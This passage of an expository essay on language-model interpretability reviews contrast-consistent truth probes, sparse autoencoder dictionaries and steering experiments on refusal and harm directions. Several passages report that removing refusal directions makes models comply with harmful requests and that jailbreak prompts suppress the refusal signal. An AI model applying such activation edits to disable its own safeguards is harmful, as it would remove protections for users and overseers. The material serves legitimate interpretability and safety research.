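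A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Any probe can be made to answer *g* on every question by replacing both probabilities with 1 minus their value wherever its answer differs from *g*. If the original values were 0.9 and 0.2, the new ones are 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency term is 0.01 in both cases. The original confidence term treats values near 0 and near 1 differently, so Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetrical version, the square of the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). This is also 0.01 before and after the change, so the loss stays the same.

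These results, like the theorem of Sutter and colleagues about alignment maps, show that unwanted solutions exist, but not that a search will find them. A linear probe may be unable to express most properties of questions. Farquhar and colleagues therefore planted distractions in the prompts and checked what the search found. In one test, where the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, they added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting point, separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

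A more realistic distraction was the opinion of a character called Alice. When the prompt included Alice's opinion of the review, the probes predicted that opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another test, the prompt didn't include Alice's opinion of the text, only a description of Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and gives the wrong answer whenever a text is about a company. Nearly half the probes predicted Alice's answer on texts about companies, while doing well on other topics. Probes trained on labels still worked in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the right information, but the relations failed to single it out.

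A model trained to follow instructions was less affected by the "Banana" test, and the probes reliably tracked Alice's opinion only after she had repeated it several times. Farquhar and colleagues also say they don't know whether the probes had found a representation of her opinion, because a probe that only checked whether the word in her opinion matched the last word of the prompt would give the same results.

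In Lewis's terms, the theory has too many realisations, so "the model's truth feature" doesn't name anything unless something besides the relations reduces the number of candidates.

### Replies and newer results

Collin Burns had anticipated part of this objection and argued that a model would have only a few truth-like features, so one could list them and work out which represents the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues reply that a model trained on the internet can be expected to represent the beliefs of many people, parties and cultures. Adding Hänni's further relations would rule out "Banana" and "Shed", which don't obey the rules of logic, but would be less effective at ruling out Alice's beliefs, because a consistent person's beliefs obey those rules too.

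A different reply is that the relations were never the main reason the method worked. Schouten and Bloem trained probes with each half of the loss on five datasets where the method performs well. Accuracy was between 81% and 100% with the confidence term alone, but only 60% to 70% with the consistency term alone. The consistency term alone allows the trivial solution of always answering 0.5, but blocking that solution in other ways didn't help. The confidence term favours directions along which activations vary a lot. If the pairs have been chosen well, truth is often one of the largest differences left between them, so the search finds it. This explains the successes of 2022 and the failures of 2023.

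Schouten and Bloem conclude that a pair's readings should cancel out relative to how much they vary. This criterion has an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on the starting point. The solution also indicates whether a dataset isolates one contrast or mixes several. This makes the search more reliable, but a planted opinion that divides the data cleanly would still meet the criterion.

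The choice of contrast matters as much as the search. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports that the standard contrast direction mostly encodes "answer-ness", and is far worse at separating correct from incorrect answers than a direction designed for correctness. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which used probes trained with labels, found that the direction for truth among affirmative statements and the more general truth direction are more alike in more capable models. If that trend continues, the idea of a single truth direction may fit strong models better than it fits the models in the early experiments.

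In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a broader set of tests on Llama 3.1, a model from 2024. They gave it correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, and added irrelevant features to some of them. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with a solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Accuracy fell further when the distraction was likely to be more prominent for the model.

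Another test used politicians' statements, each labelled for accuracy and political leaning. Even with a prompt about accuracy, nearly every method produced labels that agreed better with political leaning. The exception combined many probes, which helped in some tests but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues also tried a remedy that Walter Laurito and colleagues had proposed in 2024, which sorts the pairs into clusters and subtracts each cluster's own average. In principle, this removes a difference like the one between "Banana" and "Shed". The remedy didn't change their overall conclusion, although they didn't run it on every dataset.

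Anyone who used such a search to find the harm state *h*, with pairs of texts that call a request harmful or harmless, would face the same difficulty. Alarming vocabulary satisfies both relations, and so does the opinion of whoever the prompt quotes about the request. Either could easily be more prominent in the activations than harm. Trusted labels would expose the mistake, but the search is attractive mainly because it is supposed to work without them.

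## Evidence from sparse decompositions of activations

Researchers use probes to look for a chosen concept in a network's activations. Sparse autoencoders instead split activations into thousands or millions of parts without using labels, and researchers then check which parts match concepts. If a network has its own units of representation, and some of them correspond to dogs or harmful requests, this method could find them without anyone deciding in advance what to look for.

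The parts that engineers build into a network are poor candidates for the units that realise high-level concepts. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention heads, like neurons, are polysemantic, and that whole layers seem too coarse.

### How superposition works

According to the superposition hypothesis, an activation **x** with *n* numbers is a sum of feature directions,

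**x** = a₁**f**₁ + a₂**f**₂ + … + a_m**f**_m

where *m* is much larger than *n* and nearly all the strengths a₁ … a_m are zero on any one input. Imagine a layer with two neurons and three features, for dogs, cars and trees, whose directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

| In the picture | Activation | Dog, car and tree readings |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
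| Dog and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 |
| Dog, car and tree | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

If the next layer sets negative readings to 0, it recovers the dog perfectly when only the dog is present. It also detects the dog and the car together, though at half strength. With all three present, the features cancel out and every reading is 0. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. This is plausible for most concepts, since most sentences have nothing to do with dogs or coffee.

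### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions and strengths from the activations. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe its two halves, an encoder and a decoder:

**s** = σ(W_enc **x** + **b**_enc)

**x̂** = W_dec **s** + **b**_dec

The list **s** has one number for each entry in the dictionary, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction belonging to one entry, so the decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the active entries. Training minimises

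‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λS(**s**)

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, often the sum of the numbers in **s**, and λ sets its weight. Some versions, called TopK, have no penalty and keep only the *k* largest values. Neither term depends on human concepts or on what the network later does with the activation.

Each entry has two vectors: the encoder weights, which determine when it is active, and the decoder direction, which it contributes to the reconstruction. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat the encoder as a set of probes trained without labels. They take the decoder direction as the better guide to what the network represents, because weights that detect a concept well also compensate for unrelated variation. For the same reason, a probe's weights are often a bad choice for steering.

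### How an entry gets its label

Dictionaries have too many entries for people to label by hand, so researchers use language models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) follows a procedure in which one model reads up to 15 of the passages that activate an entry most strongly and writes a short description of the entry. A second model receives the description and 100 passages, half of which activate the entry at various strengths, and guesses which ones do. The description's score is the share of correct guesses.

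In vision, *Discover-then-Name* (2024) applies a sparse autoencoder to CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same space. It then names the autoencoder's dictionary entries using CLIP's representations of a large vocabulary. An entry for dogs could get its name this way without anyone labelling pictures.

Joshi and colleagues point out that a high score shows only that the description predicts when an entry is active, and does not establish the entry's causal role. As with other recordings, the score tests much more of a dog detector's role than of a refusal state's.

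### Entries that fit their labels

Some entries pass further tests. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* examines dictionaries of about 32,000 entries for each layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. An entry in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" is active on "coffee", "espresso" and their German and Japanese equivalents. Its activity rises steadily across four groups of sentences that run from quantum physics to cappuccino.

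Strengthening or suppressing the entry also changes the output. The unmodified model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but with the entry strengthened it wrote about coffee. Another prompt described a part of the Swedish breakfast that grows mainly in Brazil. The model normally continued with "100% Arabica coffee", but with the entry suppressed it wrote "100% natural" and then wrote about vitamins.

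Strengthening a more abstract entry, for regret and mourning, turned "The best thing that ever happened to me was" into the start of a sad story. Another was active on phrases such as "would have", and strengthening it filled the model's account of photosynthesis with hypotheticals. On these texts, such entries also meet both of Freiesleben's criteria.

### Coffee, coffins and cups of poison

Layer 29 has an entry labelled "references to coffee" that is also active on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it, the model continued a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". The entry's activation and its effect on the output are both tied to the letters "coff" rather than to coffee. Similarly, an entry labelled as relating to Morocco is active on "morsel" and "morals".

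Steering alone would probably not have exposed the first mistake. Someone who suppressed the entry only on prompts about hot drinks would have seen fewer mentions of coffee in the output and taken this as confirmation. Telling the two roles apart requires an input on which they differ, such as a prompt about a funeral.

Other labels were inaccurate in other ways. An entry labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active on words that followed "cup of", including "poison". Another, labelled as being about climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

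Layer 18 has five entries with labels about coffee. For each label, the researchers chose ten fitting phrases, such as "WiFi" for café culture and "Pinot Noir" for wine and coffee. If the labels were accurate, each entry should be the most active one on its own phrases, but only two of the five were. On Lewis's rule, "the coffee detector in layer 18" names something only if one candidate clearly comes closest to fitting that description. The entry for coffee and related terms may qualify, because it responded most consistently to all five groups of phrases. The activity of the other four entries mostly doesn't reflect the distinctions in their labels.

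The study uses hand-picked examples, so it doesn't measure how common such failures are. But it shows that a label is a hypothesis about an entry's role, and that an entry can still be meaningful when its label is wrong.

### Splitting and absorption

The entries also depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a dictionary of one million entries had one entry for San Francisco, a dictionary of four million had two, and a dictionary of 34 million had eleven. This splitting does little to weaken a claim about a causal role, because the eleven entries together might fill the role that the single entry filled.

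A more serious problem is that the sparsity penalty can favour the wrong way of dividing activations into features. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six entries would match the network, but a blue square would activate two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine entries, one for each combination, so that only one is active at a time. The penalty is lower for the larger dictionary, even though its entries don't correspond to the network's own variables.

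Absorption, which Barez and colleagues list among the method's known failures, has a similar cause. Suppose a network represents a poodle by adding a poodle direction, (0, 1), to its dog direction, (1, 0), which gives the activation (1, 1). Separate entries for the two directions would each have the value 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single entry along (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs the same activation with a value, and therefore a penalty, of 1.41. Training therefore favours a poodle entry that has absorbed the dog direction, and the general dog entry does not activate on poodles.

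That dog entry would not activate on poodles, so it would fail the Ramsey sentence's requirement of a response "whatever the breed", even though the network's own dog state would be active on every poodle. Ablating the entry would leave that state intact in pictures of poodles. An investigator could wrongly conclude from the failed requirement that the network has no proper dog detector, and from the ablation that it labels poodles without using one.

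### No unique set of units

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionaries are complete, and whether their entries are atomic, meaning they don't break down into smaller entries.

To test whether dictionaries were complete, researchers moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. An entry that improves the reconstruction of the layer's activations adds information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates information already there. In a dictionary of 1,536 entries, 657 had no close counterpart in one of 768, including an entry for the phrase "make sure". Entries of this kind generally improved the reconstruction.

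"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether dictionary entries can be split into smaller parts by training a second, smaller sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in a dictionary. This split an entry for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

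The second test matters less for functionalism than the first. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they may not capture everything in the Einstein entry. Even if they did, the entry could still have a causal role of its own. Similarly, in Lewis's example, a lock's being unlocked consists of the alignment of several discs.

The lack of a unique dictionary is a bigger problem for claims that a particular entry is *the* feature for a concept. Hu and colleagues cite 2026 work in which individual entries varied between independently trained dictionaries, while the subspaces they occupied recurred. If that holds generally, a claim that a subspace of several dimensions realises a concept will hold more often after the dictionary is retrained than a claim about a single entry.

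### Dictionaries for random networks

A test for learned concepts should give a low score to a network with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. They then used a language model to assess whether the words highlighted in a passage fitted the label of an autoencoder feature. In many settings, the labels for random networks scored about as well as those for trained ones, especially with the larger models.

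Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each occurrence of a word got a new random vector. This suggests that the other scores were higher because even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time. A dictionary can therefore have an accurately labelled entry for the word "coffee" even though the network has learned nothing about coffee.

Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct tokens activated each entry. Entries in random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while those in trained networks responded to a wider range, which grew in later layers. The Llama entry's response to coffee in Japanese is therefore better evidence of a learned concept than a high label score would be.

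Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the network. Their strictest baselines fixed either the decoder's directions or the encoder's weights at random values and trained the rest. A looser baseline trained the decoder's directions too, but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the looser baseline nearly matched ordinary dictionaries. Its labels scored 0.87 against 0.90, and single entries detected concepts with an accuracy of 0.69 against 0.72. It scored slightly higher, 0.73 against 0.72, on a test of editing one fact about a city without changing others.

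The looser baseline is far from random, which makes these numbers less damning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with a target at right angles to the starting direction, whereas two random directions in a space this large have a cosine close to 0. The strict baselines did clearly worse on several measures. Editing scores were between 0.57 and 0.62 with fixed random directions, and only about 30% of the labels scored above 0.7 with a fixed random encoder. Even so, a largely random dictionary can pass tests that many researchers had treated as evidence of real features.

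In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, a TopK version, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that an autoencoder's entries match the features that produced the activations.

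Testing how a dictionary entry affects the output may separate real entries from random ones better than testing what activates it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that random features have uninterpretable effects on the output, even in late layers. Tests of effects are also more relevant to a refusal state.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

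Even a genuine feature may match a concept less well than something easier to find. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with other methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. The detection task included difficult cases, such as passages that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, a language model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score was their harmonic mean, which is 0 if any of the three is 0.

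| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Dictionary entry with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary entry chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
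| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Entries labelled with a concept were poor detectors of it, even though the concepts came from the dictionaries' own labels, which should have favoured the entries. Choosing an entry by its performance on labelled examples instead raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionaries often contained a good detector under another label. The entries chosen this way were slightly worse for steering, so the entry that best fits the causes in a concept's role need not best fit its effects.

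Word counts detected the concepts almost as well as the chosen entries did. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that many of the labels describe particular words and phrases. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how the methods compare on a concept like harm, which a request can involve without containing any alarming words.

Jørgensen and Hansen offer a partial rebuttal. They labelled entries using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". An entry got a tag as its label if it was active in most posts with that tag and few without it. For several of the sites, steering with these entries came close to the LoRA result from AxBench, about 0.6 on the same model, although prompting remained better. They also filtered for entries with a strong effect on the output, but removing this filter made only a modest difference, so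 entries chosen only for when they were active tended to have matching effects.

This is good evidence that some entries fill both halves of a concept's role. It is weak evidence about a typical entry, because the procedure kept only the 50 best matches from a dictionary of about 131,000 entries. The choice of concepts to test also depended on the dictionary, whereas someone studying refusal needs an entry for refusal, even if baseball has a better one.

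A third comparison, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), bears more directly on causal roles. It tested how well different methods locate the variables of a causal model inside a network. Distributed alignment search did best, while dictionary entries did no better than plain neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using non-linear functions brought substantial improvements in a follow-up competition. Given the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, these gains must be compared with results from untrained networks before they count as evidence of non-linear variables.

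### Circles and symbolic structure

Dictionary entries are single directions, so no one entry can capture a circle like the one in which some language models arrange the days of the week. Leask and colleagues cite work by Joshua Engels and colleagues (2024), who found such a circle in a cluster of entries for GPT-2. If Monday is day 0, one can write the position of day *k* as

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

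Moving forward two days from any day is then a rotation by two sevenths of a turn. Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78), so a probe that read only the first coordinate would be unable to distinguish them.

The circle also shows how steering with one entry can mislead. Suppose a dictionary has an entry for each day, and an experimenter adds Tuesday's direction to an activation for Monday, (1, 0). The result is (1.62, 0.78), which lies outside the circle at an angle halfway between the two days. A muddled answer from the model wouldn't show that it lacks a variable for the day, because the whole plane realises that variable, not any one day's direction.

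Another difficulty is that adding up directions loses their arrangement. If a sentence's representation were just the sum of directions for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would be identical. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks combine each element, or filler, with a position, or role in the grammatical sense. The representation is

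W(**f**₁ ⊗ **r**₁ + **f**₂ ⊗ **r**₂ + …) + **b**

where ⊗ multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the position's vector, and W and **b** reshape the total. Let cats be (1, 0) and dogs (0, 1), and let subject be (1, 0) and object (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" gives a table with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), while "dogs chase cats" gives the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). A plain sum gives (1, 1) for both.

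McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the activations of seven language models, replaced the real activations with its output, and found that the models behaved much as before. In one edit, they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". The model then behaved as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The formula also worked for combinations missing from its training data, such as "scientist" as a subject. This result suggests that the networks build pairs of word and position from reusable parts, although a dictionary could in principle have a separate entry for every pair.

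If refusal works like this, a model might use the same filler when a text is about declining and when the model itself refuses, and represent who is declining separately. An entry for the filler alone would then be a poor candidate for the refusal state *r*, even if its label were accurate. McCoy and colleagues studied arithmetic, logic, code and language, so whether refusal has this structure is an open question.

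### Discovering concepts nobody asked about

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) accepts that other methods may be better for acting on a known concept, and argues that the negative results all concern tasks of that kind. In AxBench, for example, the researcher supplies the concept and the method has to detect or produce it. Sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding unknown concepts, such as an unsuspected attribute that biases a model's decisions or a pattern in medical data that predicts who will fall ill.

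Investigators can reasonably use a sparse decomposition to find candidate features and other methods to test them. A list of the dictionary entries active just before refusals might reveal a reason for refusing that nobody thought to label, which a probe for harmful requests can't do. Investigators can then test each candidate with interventions and compare it with a direction fitted to labelled examples. An imperfect label for an entry does less damage here because it is only used to choose what to test.

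Dictionaries are also limited as a tool for discovery because they miss some features. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, the missed features were mostly rare, and an unexpected reason for refusal could easily be rare. Anthropic's researchers believed that even their dictionary of 34 million entries was orders of magnitude short of complete.

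## Experiments that change activations: the case of refusal

A state counts as refusal mostly because of its effect on a model's replies, so the obvious way to test a candidate is to change it and see what the model does. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues did this with 13 open chat models. They found a direction in each model such that adding it made the model decline harmless requests and removing it made the model less likely to decline harmful ones.

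People began to talk about "the refusal direction". Since then, researchers have found many directions with much the same effects, a separate direction for harm, and kinds of refusal that the original direction hardly affects. Most of these findings are compatible, because a direction can control refusal without being the state that realises it.

### What adding and removing a direction can show

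Researchers usually call a direction sufficient for refusal if adding it makes a model decline requests it would otherwise answer, and necessary if removing it makes the model answer requests it would otherwise decline. Both terms have a weaker meaning here than in logic, because the results hold only for the prompts tested, and usually for most of those rather than all.

Neither test shows that a direction is the only realiser of refusal, or that the model uses it in normal operation. Touching two wires together is enough to ring a doorbell, even though visitors normally ring it by pressing the button. The main fuse is necessary for the bell, but also for the lights and the oven. The harm state *h* would pass both tests for safety refusal, although it only causes the refusal state *r* and does not itself realise refusal.

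A direction can even pass both tests when the network's own refusal state lies along a different direction. In a toy example, a layer has two neurons. Harmful requests produce the activation (2, 0), harmless ones produce (0, 0), and the rest of the network refuses if the sum of the two numbers is more than 1.5. The second neuron stays at 0 in ordinary use, so the refusal state is the first neuron being at 2. An experimenter who doesn't know this tries four directions. The table gives the sum after adding three times each direction to a harmless activation, and after removing the direction from a harmful one.

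| Direction | Total after adding | Total after removing |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 (refuses) | 0 (answers) |
| (0, 1) | 3 (refuses) | 2 (refuses) |
| (0.96, −0.28) | 2.04 (refuses) | 0.69 (answers) |
| (0.28, 0.96) | 3.72 (refuses) | 1.31 (answers) |

The direction (0, 1) is sufficient but not necessary, because no request activates the neuron it belongs to. The last two directions are at right angles, but they and every direction between them pass both tests. The experimenter could therefore report a two-dimensional family of refusal directions even though the network has a single refusal state.

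Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a more general argument that steering can't single out one direction. For a small enough change, adding a vector **v** at strength α changes the output scores by about α**Jv**, where the matrix **J** records how strongly each score responds to each activation. If some other vector **v**₀ has no effect on the scores, so that **Jv**₀ = 0, then

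**J**(**v** + **v**₀) = **Jv**

and the two steering vectors **v** and **v** + **v**₀ are indistinguishable by their effects. In the two-neuron network, (1, −1) is such a **v**₀ because it leaves the total unchanged.

The proof has a gap, because **J** differs from prompt to prompt. A vector that has no effect on one prompt may affect another, and the proof doesn't show that there are vectors with no effect on any prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath also ran experiments on five traits, such as formality and sentiment, but not on refusal. Adding random perpendicular vectors changed the results of steering by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. Two steering vectors for sentiment pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.54, and still had similar effects. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as evidence that very different vectors can be equivalent, but a simpler explanation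 is that neither vector had much effect.

### Cones of effective directions

For refusal itself, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effects instead of starting from average activations. They required that adding more of a direction make refusal more likely, and that removing it end refusals of harmful requests without changing the replies to harmless ones. Many directions met these conditions, and they formed cones. A cone with *N* dimensions contains every direction of the form

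λ₁**b**₁ + λ₂**b**₂ + … + λ_N**b**_N

where the vectors **b** are at right angles to one another, no λ is negative, and at least one is positive. A negative λ would mean moving against one of the directions, which could weaken refusal. With two dimensions, the cone is a quarter of a plane, like the family in the two-neuron example.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their larger activation vectors leave more room for separate directions. The cones show that more than one direction can control refusal. They don't show that models have several refusal states, since a cone can surround a single state.

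The number of dimensions researchers find also depends on the test they use. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) ranks directions by importance and reports different results for removing and adding them. In a Qwen 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the leading direction could both remove and induce refusal. The second induced refusal on some harmless sentences but soon made the model produce nonsense, and the next three had little or no effect when added. The *RFM-AGOP* paper leaves open whether this reflects an implementation mistake or a misunderstanding of how refusal is laid out. If the result holds, the lesser directions may carry something that refusals need, such as their wording, but be unable to trigger refusal.

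Training can also change the number of dimensions. According to *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), training a model on refusals with more varied openings can raise the stable rank of its refusal activations, a measure of how many dimensions they effectively spread over. A model that always begins "I'm sorry, but I can't" may therefore use fewer dimensions than one that declines in a dozen ways, even if both decline the same requests for the same reasons, so the number of dimensions is a poor guide to the number of concepts.

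Researchers also disagree about the shape of refusal's representation. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) lists earlier work that describes it as linear, as affine or as a subspace with several dimensions. If it is affine, the absence of refusal corresponds to a nonzero reading, which matters for claims about necessity. If harmless requests normally give a reading of 3, an ablation that sets the reading to 0 puts the model in a state that no request produces, and a change in its replies may result from that abnormal state.

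Some evidence suggests that different steering vectors work through the same mechanism. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports that refusal vectors obtained by different methods act through functionally similar circuits, and that about 10% of the connections between a model's components are enough to reproduce the effect. But this finding is about how a model reacts to an added vector, and a harmful request might lead to refusal through a different mechanism.

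### Right angles and causal independence

The vectors at the edges of a cone are at right angles, so removing one from a layer's activations doesn't change the component along another in that layer. This independence within a layer doesn't establish that the vectors are separate mechanisms.

Removing a direction **v** from an activation can change the reading along an orthogonal direction **u** after the next layer. Let **v** be (1, 0) and **u** be (0, 1), and suppose the next layer adds the first number to the second whenever the first is positive. The layer then turns the activation (2, 1) into (2, 3). If an experimenter removes **v** beforehand, the activation is (0, 1) and the layer leaves it unchanged, so the reading along **u** is 1 instead of 3.

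Wollschläger and colleagues observed the same thing in real models. When they removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers, and this happened whichever one they removed. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Call the two directions **u** and **v**. Write **x**_ℓ for the activation at layer ℓ in a normal run, and **x**_ℓ^(−v) for the activation when **v** is removed throughout. The two directions are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

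cos(**x**_ℓ, **u**) = cos(**x**_ℓ^(−v), **u**)

and the same holds with **u** and **v** exchanged. They found several directions that roughly met this condition and still affected refusal, although the effects became weaker as the search went on. The effects also partly added up. They concluded that several independent mechanisms drive refusal.

That conclusion is reasonable if "mechanism" means a route to refusal, but several routes can lead to one refusal state. In the small causal model of general refusal, a harmful request (*h*) and an instruction to decline (*c*) are separate causes of the refusal state *r*, and removing *h* leaves *c* unchanged. Two directions that tracked *h* and *c* could therefore be representationally independent in a model with only one *r*. Wollschläger and colleagues also acknowledge that optimising every direction towards the same target replies may have limited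 their search's ability to find fully distinct mechanisms.

They also asked whether a model ever uses these directions, or whether they are out of reach of any text. Specially optimised text changed the reading along one of them, so text can reach that direction. This does not show whether ordinary requests use it. In the two-neuron network, ordinary inputs would not use the direction (0, 1).

### Separating harm from refusal

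Researchers usually estimate a refusal direction by comparing harmful requests, which a model mostly refuses, with harmless ones, which it mostly answers. Because harmfulness and refusal are correlated in these data, the resulting direction could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of the two. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates them using cases where a model complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

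They recorded activations at the end of the user's request and again at the end of the whole prompt, just before the reply begins. At the first point, harmful requests that the model then accepted tended to resemble other harmful requests, and harmless ones that it then refused tended to resemble other harmless ones. At the second point, activations instead grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. The refused harmless requests are especially informative because models often refuse such requests over an alarming word. If activations at the first point tracked only alarming words, we would expect these requests to resemble harmful ones there.

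Each point gives its own direction, and Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two in Llama 2. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so both count as refusal directions if sufficiency is the only test.

To tell them apart, Zhao and colleagues devised a task that reverses the usual reply. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. The correct answer for a harmful request is then a word that normally opens a helpful reply, while the correct answer for a harmless one, such as their example of making a cake, sounds like a refusal.

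| Request in the question | Usual answer | After changing the harm direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | "No" (direction reversed) | "No" |

These results are typical but did not hold in every case. Adding *h* made the model call a cake recipe harmful, as one would expect. The second row is the clearest evidence that the refusal direction is different from *h*. If adding the refusal direction made requests seem more harmful, the model would have kept answering "Certainly".

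The same row also raises a doubt about the refusal direction. A state that fits the role of *r* should have made the model decline to answer the question, but this direction apparently made it answer "No", which was wrong. The direction may therefore do something shallower than *r*, such as favouring words that often appear in refusals.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) provides a better case. In its experiment, models that write out their reasoning classified requests. Steering a model away from compliance led it to abandon the task, saying that it could not assist. Steering it away from perceived harmfulness led it to classify the request as safe. These effects are close to what the two Ramsey roles predict.

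Further evidence comes from cases where *h* occurs without its usual effect. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreak prompts lower the refusal signal while the harm signal still marks the request as harmful. They also found that training a model to accept harmful requests barely changes its harm signal. A detector based on this signal performed as well as or better than Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to recognise unsafe requests. *HARC* (2026) treats the gap between harm and refusal as a weakness and fine-tunes models to link the two directions.

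The representation of harm also seems to form partly before refusal training. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, an exploratory study of a model at different stages of training, found that harm directions from late in pretraining, when a model only learns to predict text, could modestly steer the finished model. Directions from later stages steered it much more effectively. Learning to predict text about crime and injury could lead a model to represent harm before anyone trains it to refuse requests.

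Other states can also influence refusal. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) places refusal downstream of the persona a model has adopted. A persona direction could therefore change how often a model refuses without being a refusal state or a harm state, just as someone playing a villain may agree to things they would normally decline.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that have nothing to do with harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven categories of refusal in three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six concerned safety and policy, including crime, hate speech and professional advice. Two concerned the model's limits, such as requests to transcribe a recording or questions that treat the model as a person. Two covered requests that were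 incomplete or had no determinate answer, and the last covered excessive caution. For each category, the researchers computed a direction from the difference between the model's average activations on requests it should decline and on harmless requests.

Joad and colleagues describe cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical for Gemma 2, but many pairs of directions fell outside that range. The directions for hate speech and crime had a cosine of 0.92, while those for general safety and incomplete requests had a cosine of only 0.13. Repeated estimates for the same category usually agreed at 0.95 or above, so these differences aren't just noise. The directions fell into two groups, one for safety and policy and one for limits and unclear requests.

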